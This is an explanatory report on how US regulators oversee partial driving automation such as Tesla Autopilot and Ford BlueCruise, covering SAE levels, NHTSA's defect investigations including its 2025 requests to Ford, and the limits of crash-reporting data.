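# How regulators investigate partial driving automation: Tesla Autopilot, Ford BlueCruise and other highway driver-assistance systems

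## What is partial driving automation, and who oversees it in the United States?

Partial driving automation is driver assistance that steers the car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver keeps watching the road and stays ready to take over at any moment. The best-known examples in the United States are Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise. These systems are common. GM (2026) counts nearly 750,000 vehicles with Super Cruise in North America. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, investigates when it suspects that a defect in such a system puts people at risk. Much of its investigators' work then concerns how the car and the driver divide the work of driving.

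### How the car and the driver divide the work

A basic system combines adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver sets, slows the car to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead, and speeds up again when the lane clears. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane, usually using a camera to detect the painted lines. With only one function on, the driver must still either steer or control the speed. With both on, the driver can take their feet off the pedals, and the car corrects its own steering for as long as the lane markings stay visible. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the notice that opened one of the agency's inquiries, defines Tesla's Autopilot as the simultaneous use of Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer, Tesla's names for the two functions.

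The human driver does the rest of the driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates crashes, and its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists the driver's duties as monitoring the surroundings, detecting hazards, and detecting failures of the automation. The last duty is awkward because the driver has to notice both a hazard, such as a stopped truck, and that the car isn't responding to it.

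Drivers can find it hard to foresee when a driver-assistance system will not respond. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors have never registered as moving. The company told the NTSB that at long range its sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and that needless hard braking endangers the traffic behind. That tradeoff is defensible, but the owner's manual left out the 65 mph limit and warned only in general terms that the function does not avoid crashes. A driver used to the car slowing for stopped traffic in town could not have learned from the manual that it would not do so at interstate speeds.

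Automatic emergency braking is separate from partial driving automation. It applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has braked too little or not at all, and it works equally well when the driver is controlling the car entirely by hand. SAE International's *J3016_201806 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) excludes such functions from driving automation because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. A Mach-E driver could switch off emergency braking after starting the car and still engage BlueCruise, but the setting returned to "on" at the next start.

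The Mach-E's emergency braking is weakest in much the same situations as its adaptive cruise control, which limits its value as a backup. Emergency braking activates only when camera and radar data together give high confidence that an object is a real hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to reach that confidence when the car approaches a stationary vehicle at high speed in conditions such as darkness.

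### The SAE levels

Engineers and regulators classify these systems on a scale published by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. The current edition, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels. Level 0 is no automation. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2, partial driving automation, it handles both while the driver constantly supervises. A Level 3 car does all the driving within set conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car doesn't need a human to take over within its set conditions, and a Level 5 car isn't limited to set conditions. NHTSA uses this scale in all its publications and regulatory actions.

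The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, explains that at Levels 0 to 2 "you are driving", even with your feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, while from Level 3 upwards you are not driving when the feature is engaged. Unlike Level 2 systems, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, let drivers look away from the road in narrowly defined conditions and, as EVMagz reports, gave them 10 seconds to resume control when prompted.

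The law also treats the two differently. Mercedes could sell Drive Pilot only in California and Nevada, because only those states' motor vehicle departments had approved it, according to Fortune (2024). Automakers can sell Level 2 systems nationwide without similar approval.

For now, Americans can buy cars with partial automation but not with Level 3 systems or higher. Mercedes dropped its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in January 2026, though Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, reports that the decision is temporary. BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system too, and S&P Global (2026) quotes its research chief as saying that demand is too low to make the technology profitable. GM plans an "eyes-off" system for 2028. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that Tesla aims to bring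 unsupervised driving to customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only where its own taxi service already runs.

A level describes the role that the maker assigns to the driver, so it is a poor guide to how much the car can do. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) turns at junctions and stops at traffic lights, while the original BlueCruise kept the car in one motorway lane. Both are Level 2 because their makers require the driver to supervise.

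### The main systems on American roads

Level 2 systems differ most in whether the driver must hold the steering wheel and in where the systems work. Hands-on systems require the driver to hold the wheel and usually check by measuring small forces on it. Hands-free systems drop that requirement and rely on a camera pointed at the driver's face.

The Mach-E had both a hands-required mode and a hands-free mode. The hands-required mode had no restriction on road type, accepted set speeds up to 113 mph, and displayed a warning after 15 seconds without any force on the wheel. The hands-free mode worked only on pre-mapped highways, at up to 80 mph, while the camera continuously monitored the driver. If the driver accelerated past 80 mph, the car returned to the hands-required mode and indicated the switch by changing an icon on the instrument panel.

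The systems also differ in whether they are limited to mapped roads. Ford confines hands-free driving to what it calls Blue Zones, which cover 97% of controlled-access highways in the United States and Canada. Kelley Blue Book puts that network at over 130,000 miles. Super Cruise began on divided highways too, but GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) adds secondary roads that the company has mapped and that have clear lane markings. GM's *Autonomous Driving* gives a total of more than 600,000 miles. Tesla does not restrict its more advanced product in this way, and the owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* allows its use on any type of roadway, including residential streets. The roads, speeds and conditions that a system is built for are called its operational design domain.

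| System | Where it works | What the driver must do, and how the car checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot (older cars) | Intended for multi-lane roads with clear lane markings | Hands on the wheel; prompts to apply slight force, then escalating warnings |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Any type of road; engages below 85 mph | Eyes on the road; cabin camera, plus wheel prompts when the camera has no clear view of hands and arms |
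| Ford BlueCruise, hands-free mode | Blue Zones on controlled-access highways | Eyes on the road; camera tracks gaze and head position |
| GM Super Cruise | Mapped divided highways and some mapped secondary roads | Eyes on the road; camera tracks attention, and a light bar on the wheel shows when hands may come off |
| Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro | Point to point, including city streets | Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road |
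| Mercedes Hands-Free Highway Assist | Approved highways, up to 85 mph | Eyes on the road; hands may come off |

Mercedes's systems are only just arriving. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes an early-access programme for selected Californian customers in December 2026 and a national release the following spring.

Tesla's product names need careful use because the products have changed. In January 2026 the company stopped including Autopilot on new cars in the United States. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control remains standard, but Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026) reports that buyers of a new Model 3 or Model Y who want the car to keep its lane must now subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) at $99 a month. Many older cars still have Autopilot, and NHTSA's 2024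 notice covered an estimated 2.03 million Teslas in the United States equipped with it. Tesla still uses the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, but *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that it now sells the product in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving".

The instructions have also changed. Edmunds' *Is Our Tesla Model Y's Full Self-Driving Tech Really Worth $8,000?* quotes an earlier edition of the manual, which called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) "a hands-on feature" and told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The current page calls for a "fully attentive driver" instead. Comparisons of crashes from different years therefore include drivers who were given different instructions.

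### Why supervising is hard

Someone who steers by hand gets constant feedback, because the car drifts within seconds if their attention lapses. Automation removes that feedback and leaves the driver waiting for a rare event. GM reports that its customers average about 24 minutes of hands-free driving per trip when they use Super Cruise. Nothing goes wrong on nearly all of those trips, so drivers learn to feel that watching is unnecessary. The Edmunds reviewer found that monitoring the Tesla properly took as much concentration as driving it himself, but a few paragraphs later he praised the system for letting him stretch or relax a little on an open freeway. The NTSB calls this loss of vigilance automation complacency. The danger grows quickly with speed. The Mach-E's monitoring system let drivers look away for five continuous seconds before its first alert, and at 70 mph a car covers more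 than 500 feet in that time.

### Who oversees the systems

No federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale in the United States. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA checks compliance afterwards. In European countries, an authority approves each type of vehicle before it reaches the market.

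Self-certification constrains manufacturers only where a standard exists. NHTSA has recently issued one for automatic emergency braking, but no standard specifies how a Level 2 system must steer, where it may operate or how closely it must monitor the driver. The NTSB criticised this gap in its 2026 report. A manufacturer can therefore release a new system on its own judgement and keep changing it after the sale. Ford has taken BlueCruise from version 1.0 to 1.5, adding automatic lane changes, and both Ford and Tesla update customers' cars wirelessly.

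NHTSA regulates these systems mainly through its authority over safety defects. Federal law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the vehicles meet every standard. The agency investigates in formal stages, and an investigation can end in a recall. A manufacturer cannot always defend a system by saying that the driver ignored the manual. In its December 2023 recall filing, Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and NHTSA had linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes.

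The NTSB has no such power. It determines the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes, which the recipients may decline. In its 2026 report on two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB made three new recommendations to NHTSA, two to Ford and one to the Department of Transportation. It also repeated its 2022 recommendation that NHTSA require new vehicles to have equipment that detects drunk drivers, and faulted the agency for missing the legal deadline for requiring this kind of technology.

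States license drivers and write traffic laws. They also license the companies that build and sell cars. California threatened to suspend Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days over advertising it considered misleading, and Ro (2026), in *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles*, thinks this threat is probably why Tesla discontinued the feature. States mostly regulate the technology itself only above Level 2. Tesla's taxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area still has a safety driver in every car, which Lambert attributes to the company's reluctance to give California the data the state requires from anyone operating above that level.

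## How does NHTSA investigate a suspected defect in driver-assistance software?

No federal standard covers partial driving automation, so NHTSA generally has to show that a system is defective before it can force a change. Its Office of Defects Investigation gathers evidence in stages, starting with complaints and crash reports. A case can end in federal court, but most end much earlier because the manufacturer agrees to a recall or the evidence is too weak. Investigators look for defects in the legal sense, which is broader than the everyday one.

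### What counts as a safety defect

Under the Safety Act of 1966, a safety defect is a vehicle defect in "performance, construction, a component, or material" that exposes the public to an unreasonable risk of crashes, or of death or injury in a crash. Because the list includes performance, a car can be defective even when every part works.

The leading interpretation of "defect" comes from the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as the Wheels case. The court held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes "reasonably foreseeable" abuse by owners. A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that unforeseeable abuse caused the failures. The case concerned about 200,000 GM pickup trucks sold with an optional three-piece wheel that sometimes failed suddenly. GM blamed owners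 for overloading the trucks with campers and argued that only failures in trucks used within its specifications could count. The government argued that a large number of failures was enough, whatever the cause. The court rejected both positions, overturned the ruling against GM, and left the question of overloading for a trial.

Each truck in the case carried a plate giving a maximum loaded weight of 7,500 pounds, but the real limit with those wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds. The weight table in the owner's manual left out the tyres that went with those wheels. Ford's manual for the Mach-E similarly left out the driver-assistance system's limit on braking for stationary vehicles.

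A "significant" number of failures need not be large, but it must be more than trivial. Courts consider how often comparable parts fail, how much the part matters to safe driving and how much harm its failure does. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), a dispute over the brakes of GM's 1980 X-cars, the judge explained that a significant number of failures creates a presumption of a defect, which the manufacturer must then rebut. The government still lost, and the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988) upheld the result because the government had not proved a defect across the whole class of cars. The court also called a case built on circumstantial evidence of failures "starkly different" from *Wheels*. Crashes with driver assistance engaged are often evidence of this kind, since a drunk driver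 or a badly parked truck might explain them just as well as a defect. Investigators therefore have good reason to look for the mechanism of failure as well as count crashes.

The second condition is that the defect poses an unreasonable risk of future harm. In its enforcement guidance on automated safety technologies, NHTSA (2016) wrote that a risk is generally unreasonable if the defect is likely to lead to a non-negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths. If the hazard is grave, an "exceedingly small" number is enough, and nobody needs to have been hurt yet. The agency took an even stricter view of software. Once engineers know the root cause of a hazard, it considers the software defective even if it has never failed on the road.

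In the guidance, NHTSA also applied the idea of foreseeable misuse to driver assistance. Foreseeable misuse is use against the instructions that a manufacturer could have expected. NHTSA wrote that a system that lets drivers give up control may pose an unreasonable risk if its design doesn't adequately allow for a distracted driver who suddenly has to take over. It compared this to an electronic gear selector that doesn't let drivers feel which gear is engaged. Some drivers will predictably step out of the car wrongly believing it is in park, so the designer should add an effective warning or immobilise the car when the door opens. The guidance isn't legally binding, and a court could disagree with it.

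### The argument that the driver is responsible

The driver's duty to supervise doesn't settle whether the car has a defect. Manufacturers can fairly reply that the driver accepted this duty, that the manual requires it and the Level 2 classification depends on it, and that an attentive driver would often have braked in time. But after Wheels, a manufacturer can't rely on its instructions alone, and inattention is among the most foreseeable lapses in a car that steers itself for long stretches. The Act also protects people who never saw the instructions, such as the occupants of the car in front.

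The argument is stronger in extreme cases. If a driver attaches a weight to the steering wheel to fool the sensor, the manufacturer can plausibly call this unforeseeable abuse, at least until the trick becomes common.

A better objection for manufacturers is that the software has not failed. GM's wheels broke, but when BlueCruise doesn't slow for a stationary car at 70 mph, it is doing what Ford designed it to do. NHTSA avoids this difficulty by defining failure by the outcome. Its *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), sent to Ford on 18 June 2025, describes the alleged defect as the system's failure "to avoid or mitigate a crash" with a vehicle or object ahead. A judge might not accept that definition for a feature sold on condition that the driver supervises it. NHTSA did not have to argue the point in court over Autopilot because Tesla decided to recall it in 2023.

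### Complaints, crash reports and petitions

Members of the public supply many of the leads. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), they send more than 6,000 complaints in an average month, and investigators read those about their assigned manufacturers daily. Manufacturers submit quarterly data on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and property damage, and under a separate order they report certain crashes in which driving automation was in use. NHTSA's Special Crash Investigations team examines individual crashes, and defect investigators can use its work before and after they open a case. The team's findings may explain one crash without showing that a whole model has a defect.

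Anyone can also petition NHTSA to investigate. Unlike a complaint, a petition has a deadline. The agency must grant or deny it within 120 days and publish its reasons for a denial.

Investigators rank suspected defects on a grid by how severe the harm is, how often the problem occurs, and whether a driver would notice something wrong beforehand. A fault that can kill without warning rates red, the top rank, at every frequency except the lowest. One that can kill but gives clear warning has to be much more common to rate red. A car that keeps driving towards a stopped truck gives no warning light or strange noise, so a handful of crashes could be enough for a high rank.

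A red rating does not oblige NHTSA to act. Staff discuss the leading candidates at a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting, and the director of the office decides which to investigate. NHTSA investigates few of them. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, counted an average of 17 new preliminary evaluations and four engineering analyses a year from 2018 to 2021, across all types of vehicles and defects. NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls in 2019 alone, but manufacturers began most of them without a formal investigation, often after informal talks with the agency.

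### The preliminary evaluation

NHTSA needs only evidence of a potential safety defect to open a preliminary evaluation. It publishes a notice identifying the vehicles and the problem, and sends the manufacturer an information request. It aims to finish within 120 days.

NHTSA can compel a manufacturer to answer questions without first proving that anything is wrong. Federal law lets it demand any reports it needs to enforce the Act, and the manufacturer must reply completely, accurately and on time. When NHTSA wrote to Ford in June 2025, the maximum fine for not complying was $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single continuing violation could cost up to about $10 million a year, which a large carmaker could absorb. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

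NHTSA can close the evaluation if the evidence is weak or if the manufacturer recalls the vehicles. It closed an evaluation of electrical faults in Freightliner trucks after finding only one report since 2010 and no injuries. Sometimes it closes an evaluation without a recall, as it did after Isuzu issued a repair bulletin and notified owners of trucks that moved when drivers were trying to stop. If important questions remain, NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis.

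### The engineering analysis and the letter to Ford

NHTSA aims to finish an engineering analysis within 365 days of opening it. Investigators can test vehicles at the agency's research centre in Ohio, commission surveys and request comparable data from other manufacturers. By the end, they need enough evidence of a safety defect to justify asking for a recall.

The BlueCruise investigation reached this stage in January 2025. During the preliminary evaluation, which followed two fatal crashes, Ford had told NHTSA about the limit on how its adaptive cruise control responds to stationary objects. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the threshold as 62 mph, while the NTSB gives it as 65 mph. Investigators now wanted to examine the limit and whether drivers could cope when the car reached it. The letter of 18 June contained 25 requests on these subjects, with answers due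 on 6 August.

Requests 1 to 5 cover the data needed to calculate a crash rate. Ford had to list every BlueCruise vehicle it had made for the US market, with its software version and subscription status, and give the total miles driven with the system engaged. It also had to hand over every complaint, claim, lawsuit and crash report involving a crash in which BlueCruise was, or allegedly was, engaged at any point from 30 seconds before impact, regardless of fault. Engineers can divide crashes by miles and compare software versions or models. However, NHTSA did not ask Ford to split the mileage by speed or darkness, so an overall rate could hide a problem confined to fast driving at night. The individual crash records are more useful for finding such a problem because they give the car's speed, when the system switched on or off, and any braking by the car or driver. An engineer can use them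 to work out what the car and the driver were each controlling when the hazard appeared.

Requests 6 to 10 cover changes to the system, including any Ford might introduce within the next 120 days, and what Ford had told dealers. If a later version handles stopped vehicles better, investigators can ask whether older cars could receive it too. Ford's stated reason for a change may also show when it recognised a problem.

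The most technical questions, 11 to 16, help engineers separate a malfunction from a design limit. Ford had to explain how BlueCruise should behave when it approaches an obstacle in its lane, and how that behavior varies with closing speed, lighting, the other vehicle's tail lights and its position or angle. Engineers can compare those answers with track tests and crash data. A car that performs worse than Ford predicts may be malfunctioning. If it performs as predicted and still hits the obstacle, the issue is whether the design was reasonable.

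In Request 14, NHTSA asks Ford why it restricts braking at certain speeds, how it chose the threshold and what alternatives it considered. Careful records of false alarms and the dangers of needless braking would support Ford's choice, but evidence that Ford had rejected a workable alternative would weaken its case. Requests 15 and 16 cover what Ford does to limit BlueCruise in conditions where it is more likely to fail, such as fog, roadworks or low light. If Ford knows that detection is poor in the dark but leaves the system available at full speed, investigators will want to know why.

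Requests 17 to 23 concern the driver. Ford had to provide its research on what customers think the system can do and how quickly they take over. It also had to say where, in its view, drivers may put their hands and what else they may do in hands-free mode. This evidence helps investigators judge whether an ordinary driver, even one who is paying attention, has time to notice that the car isn't braking and respond.

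In Request 23, NHTSA asks Ford for every form of misuse it considered during development and what it did about each. Ford would struggle to argue that a misuse it listed was unforeseeable, but leaving out an obvious one would suggest that it hadn't thought hard enough about its customers.

In the last two requests, NHTSA asked what Ford's own investigators had done about the fatal crashes and what they thought caused them. Ford also had to state separately whether the hardware and software were "designed properly" and whether they "performed as intended", since a system can perform as intended and still have a defective design. Ford could request confidential treatment for business information in its replies, so outsiders may be able to read the questions in full but only parts of the answers.

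### When a manufacturer refuses to recall

If NHTSA finds enough evidence of a defect and the manufacturer hasn't acted, a panel of agency experts may review the case. NHTSA can then send a recall request letter, which is not an order. If the manufacturer declines, the agency can issue an initial decision that a defect exists. The company can then present its evidence and arguments before NHTSA makes a final decision, which can include ordering a recall.

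Even then the manufacturer can refuse to comply, and the government then has to sue. The D.C. Circuit explained in Wheels that the government must prove a safety-related defect at a new trial, where the judge does not simply check whether NHTSA's conclusion was reasonable.

This route can be very slow. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported a wheel failure in September 1968, and the agency told GM the following August that the evidence showed a defect. In November 1970, it ordered GM to notify owners. The appeals court ruled in 1975, but the case still needed a trial. Both sides have strong reasons to settle on a recall before a case gets this far, and NHTSA reports that they usually do.

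### Why a software update can be a recall

Recall law requires manufacturers to disclose safety defects and fix them, whether or not the car has to go to a dealer. NHTSA treats software, including later updates, as motor vehicle equipment. A wireless update is therefore part of a recall if it fixes a safety defect, but not if it only adds a feature or fixes the music player.

A manufacturer's duties begin when it knows, or should know, that a safety defect exists. It then has five working days to file a public report describing the defect, the affected vehicles and the planned remedy. It must notify owners within 60 days of filing, provide the remedy for free and report for at least six quarters how many vehicles have received it.

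If a manufacturer fixes the defect quietly, owners and regulators lose information about it. NHTSA raised this concern in 2024 when it examined Tesla's Autopilot recall. Tesla had sent out further updates that appeared to address the same safety concerns, and the agency wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

That examination was a recall query, which NHTSA uses when it has evidence that a recall missed some vehicles or didn't fix the problem. The agency has the same power to demand information as in a preliminary evaluation, and the same 120-day target. It can close the query if the recall proves adequate, or the manufacturer can issue another recall, as GM did after a query into failing power steering on its pickups.

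NHTSA can also open an audit query to check whether a company has met its legal duties, such as reporting safety data on time. It must show that the company breached those duties, but it doesn't need to prove that any vehicle is defective. An audit query into how Mercedes-Benz handled its recalls closed after a $20 million civil penalty.

### How long investigations take, and who does the work

The Inspector General's auditors examined 35 investigations from 2018, 2019 and 2021 and found that 33 had missed their target completion times. NHTSA's procedures set no target for audit queries, so the auditors applied the 120-day target for recall queries.

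| Type of investigation | Target, in days | Average days open, 2018–19 sample | Average days open, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect petition | 120 | 339 | 175 (one case) |
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 | 617 | 296 |
| Engineering analysis | 365 | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Recall query | 120 | 488 | No cases |
| Audit query | 120 (auditors' yardstick) | 1,053 | No cases |

The apparent improvement in 2021 may not be real. Half of those cases were still open when the auditors measured them, as were 11 of the 27 in the earlier sample, so the final averages will be higher. Staff blamed the delays on limited resources, slow internal approvals, extensions for manufacturers and the time managers needed to word petition denials tactfully.

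Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023) includes NHTSA's response that it doesn't wait for an investigation to close before holding a manufacturer to account. That is a reasonable defence when a recall comes early, but it is less persuasive when the manufacturer disputes that its design is defective, because the cars stay on the road during the dispute. The BlueCruise preliminary evaluation took 267 days, more than twice the target, and another five months passed before NHTSA sent its first information request in the engineering analysis. Software can change considerably in that time, and several of the 25 requests cover only versions released since the previous letter.

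The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the number of new preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses barely changed between 2016 and 2021, even though the divisions that investigate defects and their two main supporting divisions grew from 54 employees to 88. NHTSA requested another 26 positions for its defect investigation office in its 2023 budget.

The agency as a whole has since shrunk. In February 2025, an NHTSA spokesman defended a round of job cuts, telling Fortune (2025) that the agency had kept its critical positions and was still considerably larger than four years earlier, after growing by 30% under the previous administration. In July, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025) reported that over a quarter of the staff were leaving under financial incentive programmes, though Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the department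 had not cut any safety-critical employees.

By January 2026 NHTSA reportedly had 554 active employees, 30% fewer than its 2024 peak of 790, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). The drop probably cancels out the earlier growth in staff. These totals cover the whole agency, including staff who work on fuel economy and road-safety grants, so they don't show how many defect investigators remain.

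## How does NHTSA learn of crashes, and how complete are the reports?

According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency had few sources of timely crash reports before 2021, and their quality varied by manufacturer. That year it issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires named companies to report certain crashes in which driving automation was in use. The order now applies to 106 companies, and NHTSA expects about 43 to report Level 2 crashes. It leaves a large gap because companies must report the crashes they know about but have no duty to find out about others.

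### What a manufacturer has to report

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a manufacturer must report a Level 2 crash on a public road if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if the crash had at least one of four outcomes:

- someone died;
- someone went to hospital for treatment;
- an airbag deployed;
- a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

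The outcome can involve any vehicle in the crash, so an airbag going off in the other car is enough. The order also covers crashes in which the driver tried to switch the system on but it didn't turn on.

The 30-second window matters because drivers can take over at the last moment. If a driver grabs the wheel two seconds before hitting a truck, the system may be off at impact but still have contributed to the crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) adds that drivers may be confused about whether they or the car are in control. The window also captures irrelevant crashes, such as one in which the driver switched the system off 25 seconds earlier and then ran a red light, so a report doesn't mean that the system was at fault.

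Until June 2025 there was a fifth outcome, a vehicle being towed away. NHTSA now applies it only to cars at Level 3 and above. (The NTSB's 2026 report still lists it for Level 2, but the text of the order is clear.) Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* argued that the department should strengthen the programme instead of scaling it back. NHTSA replied that it kept the kinds of report that have most informed its investigations. Dropping tow-away reports makes sense for minor collisions, but a car that drifts into a ditch may need a tow truck without setting off an airbag, and anyone investigating lane centring would want to know about it. The change also makes yearly totals from before and after June 2025 hard to compare.

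The reporting deadlines changed at the same time. Manufacturers previously had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to a hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and five days to report a crash that led only to an airbag deployment or a tow. They now have five calendar days for every reportable Level 2 crash. If they later learn something that materially changes the report, they must update it by the 15th of the following month.

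The time limit for reporting starts when the manufacturer receives "notice" of the crash, which can be weeks after it happened. NHTSA's definition of notice includes information from any source and in any form, such as a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. The manufacturer must report even if it hasn't verified the allegation.

### Whether the order will continue

NHTSA kept the order unchanged in 2026. The current version, issued in April 2025, runs until April 2028, but NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to require the reports. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid OMB number. OMB last approved the request in March 2023, for three years, and in May 2026 NHTSA announced that it was asking for another three. NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent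 regulation.

In *Docket No. NHTSA 2026-0529; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked NHTSA to end Level 2 reporting. It argued that hands-on Level 2 systems were available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year, and that manufacturers must examine every crash they hear about to see whether the order applies. Under older reporting rules, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022, though many of those vehicles had no driver assistance. The group also wanted to cut the pre-crash window from 30 seconds to five, as in a European rule.

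The group's best point is that a reporting duty that will soon cover most new cars should probably come from a regulation the public can comment on, which NHTSA's planned rule would provide. Its claim that NHTSA could rely on owners' complaints and existing reports is less convincing. Ford learned of only two of the 35 Level 2 incidents it reported up to December 2025 through a complaint to NHTSA. The agency refused to drop Level 2, noting that the reports had already informed numerous investigations.

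### Why most of the reports come from Tesla

NHTSA publishes the reports in monthly data files and began a new series in June 2025. The NTSB combined the old and new series and counted Level 2 incidents from July 2021 to December 2025. Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total. One other manufacturer reported 99 and another 60. Eight reported between 10 and 31 each, and nine reported fewer than 10 each.

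The overall total is uncertain. The NTSB's count works out to about 640 incidents a year, but NHTSA expects 3,704 Level 2 reports a year and says this is consistent with what it has received under the revised rules. Reports may have surged since June 2025, or the two agencies may be counting different things. Some companies have also labelled Level 2 systems as higher automation, or higher automation as Level 2, and NHTSA is still correcting the records.

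Much of the difference between manufacturers' totals comes from telematics, the data that a car sends wirelessly to its maker, so the totals don't show whose cars are safer. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported incidents this way. The NTSB's percentages imply that the other companies together learned of only about a quarter of theirs by telematics.

Ford collected plenty of data from its cars but could still miss crashes. Its telematics programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed, although the trade group says airbag deployment is what most often makes a crash reportable. Another feature, 911 Assist, could call the emergency services through the driver's phone after a crash, but only if the driver had switched it on. The crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was active.

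Ford therefore depended largely on people telling it about crashes. At least 92% of the incidents it screened came through its insurance service programme, and most turned out not to involve BlueCruise. Drivers or their representatives were the source for 16 of its 35 reports to NHTSA, and the source for another 11 is unknown. Telematics is listed as the source for two, but one of those involved a vehicle in which Ford was testing a system under development, and the driver reported the other, according to its description. Ford's telematics may therefore not have detected any reportable crashes in customers' cars.

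Three of the 35 incidents were fatal, and Ford learned of two of them from outsiders. Its staff found out about the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and about the one in Philadelphia about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

The NTSB thinks other manufacturers are likely to be underreporting Level 2 crashes too, given how many cars with lane centring are on the road. It cites a study of nine large carmakers, not including Tesla, which found that 54% of their 2023 model-year vehicles had the feature.

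Still, telematics can't account for the whole gap. If Tesla had reported none of the incidents it found by telematics, about 415 would remain, more than four times the next manufacturer's total. Tesla's customers may drive many more miles with the system on, or may be more likely to mention the system after a crash. They may also crash more often per mile. The reports don't contain enough information to tell.

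### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two manufacturers sell equally safe systems that their customers use equally often. Manufacturer A's cars alert it after almost every serious crash, while Manufacturer B relies on customers to phone in. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 200 million | 200 million |
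| Crashes that meet the reporting criteria | 100 | 100 |
| Share of those crashes that the manufacturer learns about | 90% | 10% |
| Reports to NHTSA | 90 | 10 |

A appears to be nine times as dangerous as B, even though both have one serious crash per 2 million miles.

Now suppose that A's customers drive 1 billion miles with the system on, five times as many as B's. At the same crash rate, they have 500 serious crashes. A reports 450 of them, 45 times as many as B reports. Dividing by mileage gives 0.45 reports per million miles for A and 0.05 for B, so A still looks nine times worse. Mileage doesn't account for crashes that the manufacturer never hears about, so a fair comparison also needs an estimate of how many are missing.

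### The missing mileage

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many miles their customers drive with the system on, or even how many vehicles they have sold. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require them to report this mileage. In its March report on the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) classed NHTSA's action as unacceptable and closed the recommendation. It replaced the recommendation with two others on detecting and recording crashes, neither of which mentions mileage.

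In May 2026, NHTSA again declined to add mileage to its crash-reporting requirements. It described the order as an "early-warning mechanism" and said it had not designed the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It can demand mileage during an investigation, as it did in its 2025 letter to Ford. This works for finding defects, since a few well-documented crashes can justify an investigation whatever the overall crash rate. But buyers and outside researchers can't calculate crash rates from the reported counts.

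The trade group raised the same problem with NHTSA, saying that the data are of limited use because nobody has adjusted them for the number of vehicles or miles travelled. It proposed that NHTSA stop collecting Level 2 reports, although manufacturers could make the reports more useful by supplying the miles.

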